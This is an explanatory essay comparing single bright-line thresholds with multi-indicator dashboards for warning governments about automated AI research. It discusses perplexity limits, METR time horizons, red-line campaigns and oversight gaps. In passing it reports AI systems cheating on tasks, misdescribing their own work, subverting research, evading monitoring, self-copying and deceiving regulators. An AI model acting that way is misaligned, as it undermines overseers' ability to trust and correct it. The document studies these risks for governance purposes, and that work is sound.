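# One Clear Line or Many Indicators: Which AI Warnings Move the Public and Governments to Act

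## What counts as a single line, a dashboard and a warning that governments act on

AI research automation means that AI systems do work that human researchers and engineers used to do in building new AI systems, such as thinking up research ideas, coding experiments, monitoring them and interpreting the results. AI systems took on coding first. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, they wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. In March 2026 they did 1% of the company's research and development work largely by themselves, while people supervised only in broad terms, and by August they did 26% of it that way. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and add that today's systems still cheat on tasks, misdescribe their own work and sometimes need a person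 to step in.

If a company automates its AI research, recursive self-improvement could follow, with AI systems building better successors that in turn build better ones. Automation in effect gives the company a bigger research staff, which produces a better AI system. That system does more of the research and does it faster, as if the staff had grown again. Most of the worry concerns software because a software improvement can go back into the research process almost at once, while new chips take years to design and manufacture.

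Such a loop speeds up if the research staff grows fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of each new discovery, and slows down if it doesn't. Economists measure this balance with r, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At those values, once AI does all of the research, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. That calculation relies on limited historical data and assumes that nothing else slows progress. The computing power that experiments need, big training runs that can last three months, and tasks that resist automation could all slow it. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains so far fall short of what the loop needs, but that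 newer systems are probably getting close.

### Why a government might want to know early

AI research automation may not produce the visible harm and public complaints that lead governments to act on most dangerous products, because companies use their strongest systems internally before anyone outside can. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) found that the American and British government institutes that test AI models did so only before public release, and had no way to track models in use inside the companies. A government could therefore learn about a rapid acceleration in AI research only after the resulting products appeared.

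A late warning is a problem because safety practices are slow to prepare. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the relevant ones take more than two years, which is longer than the year and a half in the calculation above. The two numbers come from different papers and neither is precise, but if they are even roughly right, a government that starts preparing when the acceleration begins will finish after it has happened. That is why people want a warning that arrives while everything still looks normal.

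A warning can also come too early. Slowing AI research delays medicines and much else that people want, and a government that reacts to a false alarm will find it harder to win support for acting on the next one. So the design of the warning matters. Some people want a single milestone that anyone can see AI pass, while others want a set of indicators because they think no single measure tracks the danger closely enough.

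### How many signals, and who decides the response

A bright line is a single threshold, announced in advance, that AI either has or hasn't crossed. A dashboard is several indicators shown side by side, with no fixed rule for combining them into one verdict, like a page of blood test results. A composite index is one number calculated from several indicators, like a student's grade average. A trigger is a threshold with a response chosen in advance.

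A bright line marks a level as dangerous, while a trigger also commits someone to a set response when that level is reached. A school that announces in September that it will close on any morning colder than minus twenty has set a trigger. If it announces only that minus twenty counts as dangerously cold, and leaves the head teacher to decide what to do on the day, it has set only a bright line. Whether to show one signal or many is a separate choice from whether to settle the response in advance or leave it to somebody's judgment, and people designing AI warnings have combined these choices in all four ways.

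One signal with a settled response: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A developer who exceeds the permitted amount has broken the agreement, whatever the resulting model turns out to be able to do. (The draft also outlaws some kinds of research, and there a simple count is no help.)

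Clymer and colleagues define one signal but leave the response open. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop where 20 experts agreed on a Threshold One, the point at which AI agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. They list safeguards that a company ought to have in place by then, but describe their thresholds as non-binding "communication tools, not triggers for action".

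*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six "tripwires", among them the ability to talk a non-expert through making a biological weapon and the ability to automate AI research. Each belongs in what Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment. If a model has the capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company delays the model until they are. Strictly speaking, the tripwires are six bright lines rather than a dashboard, because each has its own response and nobody has to combine them.

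In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on computing power, and how often AI systems try to subvert the work. They argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that each makes up for weaknesses in the others. They write that if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also increase, this "could raise significant concerns", but they don't say at what level it would do so or what should happen then.

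Comparing the computation limit with the 14 metrics can't separate the effects of the two choices, because the limit differs from the metrics in both. If the limit would constrain companies more, the reason might be that it is one number or that breaching it is illegal. If illegality is the reason, banning six things could work just as well.

### Single, legible and binding

Arguments for "one clear line" usually combine three properties. A warning is single if it consists of one signal. It is publicly legible if people without technical training can easily tell what it means and whether somebody has issued it. It is binding if issuing it obliges someone to act. Many warnings have only one of these properties.

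Take a limit on log-perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants AI companies to adopt perplexity as a common yardstick for safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the usual version describes the base model, before further training turns it into a product, so that a lower score means a stronger base model. The model reads a passage and, at every step, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Write p for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Then, over a passage of N tokens,

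log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score zero. With natural logarithms and one score per token, an average score of 0.7 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about one half, as a geometric mean.

Suppose the companies agreed to stop at 0.7. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has named no figure for a limit, though Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting new capabilities somewhere around 0.68 to 0.7. This limit would be a single line, because given an agreed test text and an agreed way of counting tokens, a model is either under 0.7 or it isn't. But it would mean little to a voter. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, OpenAI's models went from about 0.99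 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. On the same assumptions, that is a move from 37% to a little over 45% on the right token. Percentages are easier to understand, but they don't explain why 50%, roughly equivalent to 0.7, should be frightening when 45% was fine. Lower scores are also better, so the warning would come when the number falls. Stanciuc's article calls these figures perplexity scores, but they must be logarithms of perplexity, since perplexity itself cannot go below 1. Specialists often use the two interchangeably without confusing each other.

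The opposite kind of warning is easy to understand but measures nothing. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the alarm that followed among American legislators. Coxon's statement reports what some well-placed people believe. It would read the same whether AI research were speeding up or slowing down, and it sets no threshold that an official could announce AI had crossed.

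Neither warning is binding. The perplexity limit would become binding if companies agreed to it and someone could check that they complied, but Coxon's sentence could not, because it does not require anyone to do anything.

Threshold One falls between these cases. A newspaper reader can follow "AI agents do most of the research," but the definition is harder. A company has reached the threshold when doing without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. No company will run either experiment to find out, so the yes-or-no answer depends on an estimate, most likely made by the company itself.

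### Where a warning can fail

A warning leads to a decision only if someone measures the development, publishes the result, and gets people to understand and believe it, and someone with authority then acts. One such warning might be that AI agents now do most of the research at a large company.

A warning can be given only if someone has measured what it reports. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on metrics, point out that existing tests mostly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. Several of their own metrics need surveys or time-tracking tools that companies have not yet set up. Even a formal threshold may lack a workable test. OpenAI's safety policy treats AI self-improvement as "Critical" if, among other things, generational improvement runs at five times its earlier speed for several months. The post *OpenAI's red line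 for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the policy defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months".

Even if a company has a good metric, it may not disclose it. In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI systems in internal use or do not specify which indicators a company must report, and that voluntary reports are patchy. Some secrecy is reasonable. The proposal for 14 metrics allows companies to share some of them only with auditors or selected officials, because they reveal commercial plans or the working habits of individual employees. An indicator shared this way could still alert a minister, but it could hardly influence voters, who would not see it.

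The next requirement is that people understand the warning, and they can understand Coxon's sentence but not the perplexity limit. They may still not believe it. One senior House Democrat told Solender that people who bring such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. A measurement might have helped persuade that legislator, but only if it came from a source the legislator trusted. According to the post on OpenAI's threshold, self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 documentation with no outside evaluators.

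People can believe a warning and still do nothing. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after Coxon's post, but the House leadership gave no sign of treating the matter as pressing. Political force, which the post lacked, is how much a warning changes what legislators and officials do, beyond what they say.

A warning has to pass all five steps to lead to action. To illustrate with an invented number, if it had a four-in-five chance of passing each step, and the chances were independent, it would pass all five about one time in three. The choice between a line and a dashboard mostly affects whether people understand a warning and whether officials act on it. It may also affect measurement, since a company can prepare one test more thoroughly than fourteen. It has very little effect on whether a company discloses its results.

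### What the two camps disagree about

Both camps want governments to act in time. They disagree on four questions, and a person can favor a single line on some and a dashboard on others.

The format may affect how much attention a warning gets. Crossing a single line happens on a particular day and makes a headline, while the indicators on a dashboard drift upwards over months. But a dashboard also gives reporters more than one occasion to write about it.

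A line announced in advance may have commitment value, meaning that it makes doing nothing after the line is crossed harder to defend, because everyone can point to the announcement. That depends on the line staying fixed, and whoever drew it can usually redraw it, often with a respectable technical reason.

Officials practise blame avoidance, which means choosing actions, rules or wording that will reduce their share of the blame if things go wrong. A single clear line makes it obvious who ignored it and, if it was in the wrong place, who drew it. Officials who foresee both risks may prefer a dashboard, or prefer that someone else draw the line.

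Critics of dashboards expect that at least one indicator will always look reassuring, and that anyone who wants to wait will use it to excuse inaction. A single clear line also gives officials an excuse, because until AI crosses it, they can truthfully respond to concerns by saying that it hasn't happened yet.

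## The case for one clear line

No company or government wants to slow down alone. A company that pauses while its rivals carry on loses its lead, and a government that restrains its own companies may let another country take the lead. People who favor a single line think it eases this problem because it gives everyone one thing to agree on and outsiders can check it. When AI crosses the line, everyone will know that everyone else knows. They also think agreeing to it now requires little sacrifice because the line lies in the future. A line could do all of this even if it were a mediocre measure of danger, so the objection that any single number misses something does not by itself refute the case.

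### One thing to agree on

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't talk to each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he describes a game in which two partners separately call heads or tails and win only if their calls match. Of the 42 people he asked, 36 said heads. He also asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two hadn't agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better than 11:40 as a time to meet, but people choose it because they expect others to choose it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

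Schelling thought that limits in war work in much the same way. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe had poison gas but didn't use it against each other on the battlefield. A rule allowing some gas would have left open how much, where and against whom, and each side would have answered to suit itself. "No gas" leaves almost nothing to interpret. One shell breaks the rule, and a general who wants to use just a little can't point to another obvious place where the escalation would stop. Schelling thought "no gas" was the limit both sides could recognize and keep to, though he didn't claim it was the fairest or the most sensible militarily.

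"Automate AI research carefully" is a "some gas" rule, and so is a dashboard whose readers must decide when the indicators have become alarming. But most of the lines proposed for AI aren't "no gas" rules either. A log-perplexity of 0.7 is a point on a smooth scale, and a model at 0.71 is not different in kind. Schelling did think that round numbers attract agreement. He remarked that a car salesman who works out a rock-bottom price of $2,507.63 is practically begging the customer to relieve him of the $7.63. But that attraction is weaker than the attraction of "no gas", and a company that wants 0.69 can argue for it. The equivalent of "no gas" for AI research would be a rule that no AI system does any of it, and the companies have already gone well past that.

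### Everyone knows that everyone knows

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had decided independently and responded at the 75% rate, at least one person would have responded in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but three of eight is far below 98%.

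Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses this experiment to explain why people may not react to the approach of AGI, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since so many alarms are drills or faults, yet people hesitate over smoke and get up for the alarm. Yudkowsky attributes this to embarrassment. Someone who reacts to smoke alone may look foolish, but when an alarm sounds, everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too. Philosophers call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

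Yudkowsky concludes that AGI will have no such alarm, because no future development will suddenly make it socially acceptable to be alarmed. Supporters of a bright line can agree with him and try to create the missing alarm themselves. If governments announce today that a certain result will count as dangerous, the first official to react to it will be acting on that announcement rather than on private worry. Such an announcement would reduce the risk described by the House Democrat who said that people with extreme predictions undermine their own credibility.

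In *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck*, Grace (2021) replied that people came to worry about climate change, the ozone hole, genetic engineering, COVID and nuclear weapons without any single moment at which worrying became acceptable. Evidence piled up, some people spoke early and put up with the embarrassment, and others followed. Grace thinks most of an alarm's effects can also come about gradually. For example, a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% gives a nervous person something to cite besides a feeling.

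If Grace is right, a clear line isn't necessary, and a dashboard that worsens month after month could have some of the same effect. But concern might build too slowly. Concern about the climate grew over decades, whereas in the previous section's calculation, AI progress reaches ten times its present pace within a year and a half of full automation. COVID is a better precedent for Grace's side because governments reacted within months, though by then people were dying in large numbers. Grace also allows that people could build fire alarms on purpose, because much of what makes an alarm work is social, and lists this as one of 16 strategies.

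### Checking from outside

An inspector with one line to check needs only one test, and a company that fails it can't defend itself by pointing to other indicators that look fine. Perplexity is easy to test because the inspector needs only the model and a text the model has never seen.

Even here, two companies can get different scores for equally good predictions. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.70. If the other splits it into 1,250, its loss per token is 0.56, and it appears to be far past a limit that the first has only just reached. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem, and OpenAI staff quickly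 replied that adjusting for it was not hard. But a limit that seems to favor the company proposing it is a poor focal point, and Davidmanheim also objects that a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs correcting to be fair.

Lines about behavior are harder to check than lines about numbers. The explainer *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes how to make a behavioral line testable. Experts identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behavior, then use test cases to narrow the gray area between them. This method suits a ban on AI systems copying themselves, which is an identifiable act, much better than a ban on "power-seeking", because a system that asks for more computing power to finish its assigned job is also acquiring resources. Even with perfect definitions, according to the explainer,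 developers of today's language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay inside the line.

This leaves supporters of a single line choosing between one that outsiders can check, such as perplexity, and one that voters understand, such as "AI must not copy itself." Perplexity means nothing to most voters, and a test for self-copying can show only that a system didn't copy itself during that test.

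### Agreeing now to stop later

A future red line is easier to accept politically than a halt today. The post that criticized OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement makes this argument, although its author would prefer an immediate pause. A future line is easier to accept partly because the burden comes later and may fall on somebody else, and partly because people who disagree about AI can sign the same document. For example, somebody who thinks AI will never do two months of expert work unaided gives up nothing by promising to halt if it does, while somebody who expects it next year gains a great deal from that promise.

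The same reasoning explains why such promises might not last. When AI gets close to the line, signers who expected never to reach it find that the promise does restrict them, and the leading company has the most to lose by keeping it. This part of the case therefore depends heavily on whether leaders lose public support when they abandon a declared line, an effect political scientists call audience costs. Some people think the danger is already too great to bargain this way. Davidmanheim would start by halting all training and lift the halt once there are agreed rules.

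### Campaigns for red lines

In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes red lines as "an international coordination mechanism", which is Schelling's argument. It lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do: copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, and deceive its designers or regulators about any of these. The scientists wanted governments to register large training runs, and developers to be responsible for showing that their systems would stay within the lines.

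The rule on self-improvement comes closest to covering AI research automation, but its wording still allows most of it. AI agents could do nearly all of a company's research while a manager approves each new model and a few engineers help. The company would still have both human approval and human assistance, so it could go through most of the acceleration without crossing the line.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed on September 22, 2025, supported by more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, and more than 50 organizations. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It doesn't specify what those lines should be, which probably made it easier to sign but left governments to do all the difficult negotiating.

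In early December 2026, with less than four weeks until the deadline, governments have reached no such agreement. Companies have moved a little. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pointed to a White House accord under which AI labs agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. That promise falls well short of an enforceable prohibition. The deadline was a bright line of a sort, since anyone can tell whether governments have met it. But the campaign had no power to penalize governments for missing it, and no particular government will be held responsible if it is missed.

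The May 2026 post on OpenAI's threshold is much more specific. It proposes that AI companies halt when the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models, passes two months, with an independent body making that decision. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, or estimates how long they would take. A model with a time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at software tasks that would take an expert five hours. The post sets the threshold at two months because a good researcher needs about that long to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference will accept. It calls the exact figure somewhat arbitrary and says that committing to one in advance matters more.

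"AI can do a job that takes an expert two months" may be the best candidate for a single line that outsiders can measure and voters can follow. It needs little explanation, but the date AI would reach it depends considerably on what "two months" means. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Two months of working hours is about 330 hours, or nearly five doublings more. At the post's rate of one doubling every three and a half months, AI would reach the line around the middle of 2027. Counting every hour on the calendar makes it almost seven doublings and moves the date to early 2028, which is closer to the two years Cotra hoped for. METR's tasks measure working time, so the earlier date is the natural reading.

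The measurement is also rough. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model, because METR had few very long tasks and the best models were solving most of the tasks it had. The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at the post's rate. A government that halted AI development because of such a result would face the objection that the true value might be a year of progress away from the line. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

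### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores and proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit to staying within the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or software read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Stanciuc reports that companies would also share methods for testing models and checking each other's safety claims.

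The proposal is structured as a trigger, but Pachocki hasn't defined the threshold, the milestone or the "other measurements". OpenAI staff said afterwards that they were not making a specific proposal.

Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary tests because models quickly master the tests, while perplexity has remained the same measure for years. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the published values with the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The percentages below are calculated from these values as in the previous section, assuming natural logarithms.

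| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | under 0.8 | over 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| None yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

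Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in the last row but can't say which, and thinks nobody may be testing for them today. His urgency comes from what happened in mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single thread of internal messages. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), he warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027.

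METR's researchers then fitted two straight lines to the curve, one on each side of a break in February 2026. In the 13 models that OpenAI disclosed, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Falling from 0.76 to the upper edge of Pachocki's window would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

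People disagree about what caused the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On that account, the steep part of the curve is mostly a backlog clearing and should flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little test text, which it took from its own code. A limit on perplexity would work the same way whatever the cause, which is an advantage if the aim is to keep models from outpacing people's ability to monitor them. If the aim is to warn that AI has begun to speed up AI research, the cause matters, because a cleared backlog would set off a false alarm.

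The curve also shows that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz points out that this is because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have given no warning for most of that period. More recently the mismatch has reversed, and perplexity has broken from its trend while two capability indices, ECI and MCI, have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Pachocki acknowledges that his measure misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responds to him with Anthropic's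 own curve and three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assess a simple version of the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this version, companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. The three writers judge it would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down. Most of Pachocki's own caveats don't trouble them. They think a reasonable third party could easily put together a shared test text, and they don't need to know which score is dangerous because they want AI development to slow down right away.

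Larsen and colleagues worry more about what companies would do without crossing the line. Researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them in larger models, and this unused progress (an "overhang") could leak to a rival or allow a sudden jump in capabilities once the limit was lifted. They answer that the delay would still provide time, and that governments or companies might lift the limit slowly or never. They also worry that today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. It could then build smarter systems, starting recursive self-improvement while every company stayed within the limit.

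Companies could also game the perplexity number. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, so someone competent would have to audit the training. Pachocki's post doesn't say who would judge compliance, and the group's support depends on a reasonable third party judging it.

Larsen and colleagues would back the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused research progress. They support it anyway because they expect that companies that had accepted one real limit could add others.

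## The case for many indicators

People who favor many indicators argue that a mediocre measure of danger sometimes rates a dangerous system as safe or a harmless one as dangerous, so they won't accept one just because everyone agrees on it, as supporters of a single line can. They also doubt that the automation of AI research will ever produce a single event worth announcing. And they think that officials who learn only that AI has crossed a line won't know what to do next.

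### What AI researchers think of red lines

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was split over red lines. The interviewers had defined a red line for them as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, so some of the objectors might accept a line that only informs people.

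Even researchers who supported red lines found them hard to write. A forecaster at a nonprofit described what Field and colleagues call the specification problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway acceleration that people fear. Nobody could test whether a company has obeyed the rule "don't start an intelligence explosion." "Don't let AI do most of your research" is a little better, though companies would argue about what counts as "most" and "research." An inspector could apply the rule "don't build a model with a time horizon above two months." But METR measures time horizons on software tasks, so a company could stay under the limit with a dangerous model that is poor at long programming jobs but excellent at choosing which experiments to run.

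Some of the researchers thought compliance would be very hard to verify. Others worried that a line might be drawn so early that it blocks useful work, or too late to help. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy." A fixed rule doesn't adjust to circumstances, but flattery and persistence don't change it either.

Participants who disliked red lines often wanted transparency instead, meaning mandatory reports on how far automation has gone and more visibility into the systems companies use internally. Field and colleagues write that almost all participants favored transparency, but they count only five who clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. A person can want both, so the interviews are good evidence that researchers want more disclosure but much weaker evidence that they want it in place of red lines.

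The sample is also small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. Ten of the 25 participants came through referrals and professional contacts. The first author alone devised the categories for sorting answers, and Claude sorted the answers for the chart of views on red lines. AI researchers can judge well whether a measure tracks the danger, but they have no special knowledge of what makes a legislature act.

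### Models with the same score

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki's proposed perplexity limit. Kaplan calls pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool and wants to work with other companies on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

One, which Pachocki himself acknowledges, is that loss misses whatever the company adds later through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the examples that Anthropic gives from OpenAI's models:

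| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the agreement, while o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability, would have complied. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on capability. Patel (2026), writing about research with three colleagues outside these companies, also warns that two models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on a given task.

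Kaplan also objects that a company can change a model's loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Larsen and colleagues add that auditors might struggle to decide what counts as cheating. For example, training a model to predict several tokens at once could affect its score, whether or not the company intended that.

Kaplan's last objection is the most serious. If companies are barred from improving their base models, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. Training that rewards results can also reward cheating that only appears to achieve them. The first two drawbacks leave gaps in a perplexity limit, which may still be better than no limit. But if the limit pushes companies toward riskier methods,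 it could do harm even when everyone obeys it.

Oddly, Kaplan argues against relying on one number by pointing to another. The capability scores in his evidence come from a composite index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic's version adds the company's internal benchmarks. The post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* calls such scores a "funhouse mirror" of capability, partly because the benchmarks depend on the models that exist at the time. Still, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 seems unlikely to be entirely an artifact of the index.

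How well a measure tracks the danger can also change over time. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws that assumed bigger pretraining leads to more capable AI, just as companies turned to models that reason at length before answering. That warning applied to OpenAI's perplexity curve in 2024 and 2025, but the curve has since become informative again. Nobody setting a threshold in 2023 could have been expected to foresee either change.

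According to oaoage, Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. Pachocki's proposal also allowed for other measurements, so the two chief scientists disagree less than a dispute over one number suggests.

### A rise without a moment

Several of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to take over research gradually. One, at a leading company, objected to the idea that nothing is happening today and somebody will one day try automation and get it working. He compared AI to a growing supply of labor, with no obvious point at which it becomes something else.

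Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, supports him. It describes a progression from chatbots that supplied snippets of code to agents that edited whole files, and then to agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Different parts of research also moved at different times. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

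Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the results don't show that Claude chooses better than researchers in general. By the spring of 2026, AI was far better than people at one part of the job and still behind them at choosing goals. That makes it hard to identify, or even expect, a single day when AI research becomes automated.

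The fact that AI progress is gradual is a weaker argument against lines than it first appears. Governments often draw lines across smooth quantities, as they do with speed limits, even though a driver doesn't suddenly become dangerous at one mile an hour over. Gradual change does make any line somewhat arbitrary, and so makes it easier to argue for moving it. But gradual change can also be fast. An official who checked a dashboard in February 2026 would have seen Claude leading almost none of Anthropic's research, and by August would have seen it leading a quarter.

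### Lines that look foolish afterwards

A researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that any threshold chosen in advance would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. He said AI might reach the threshold and that doing so would turn out not to be a big deal.

AI has already crossed some plausible thresholds without any visible disaster. In five of the interviews, researchers named success in mathematics or programming competitions as the kind of milestone to watch for. An OpenAI model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad that same summer. If a government had promised in 2023 to halt AI development when that happened, it would have had to do so in 2025, and most voters would have wondered why a mathematics prize justified a halt. Another plausible threshold was AI writing most of the code at a leading company, which Anthropic passed by May 2026. People who remember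 a threshold being crossed without harm will be slower to believe the next warning.

A good early warning comes before the harm. Clymer and colleagues think most safety practices need two years or more, and a line that leaves that much time will look exactly like a false alarm for most of it. While the public waits, it can't tell a well-placed line from a badly placed one, and companies will have a strong incentive to dismiss the warning.

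A dashboard helps because people can see whether other indicators follow the first one. If AI passes a coding milestone and no other indicator changes for a year, officials can relax a little without breaking a promise. Supporters of a single line could get part of this benefit by saying, when they announce the line, how long after it is crossed they expect trouble, so that voters don't expect it immediately.

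### The same warning for different problems

Suppose AI agents do half of the research at each of two companies. When testers secretly plant sabotage in the agents' work, reviewers at the first company catch nearly all of it, while reviewers at the second miss most of it. If the line is "AI does half of the research," both companies have crossed it, but a government might ask the first only for regular reports and order the second to put people back in charge of important decisions.

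Chan and colleagues describe what separates the two companies as an oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

Automating AI research affects both how much oversight is needed and how much a company can provide. AI agents produce more experiments and code than people can comfortably read, and may make mistakes that are hard to spot, so more oversight is needed. But agents also leave detailed logs and take over routine work, so researchers have time to check the agents' work if the company wants them to. An official therefore can't tell from the amount of automation alone whether the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight provided is growing or shrinking.

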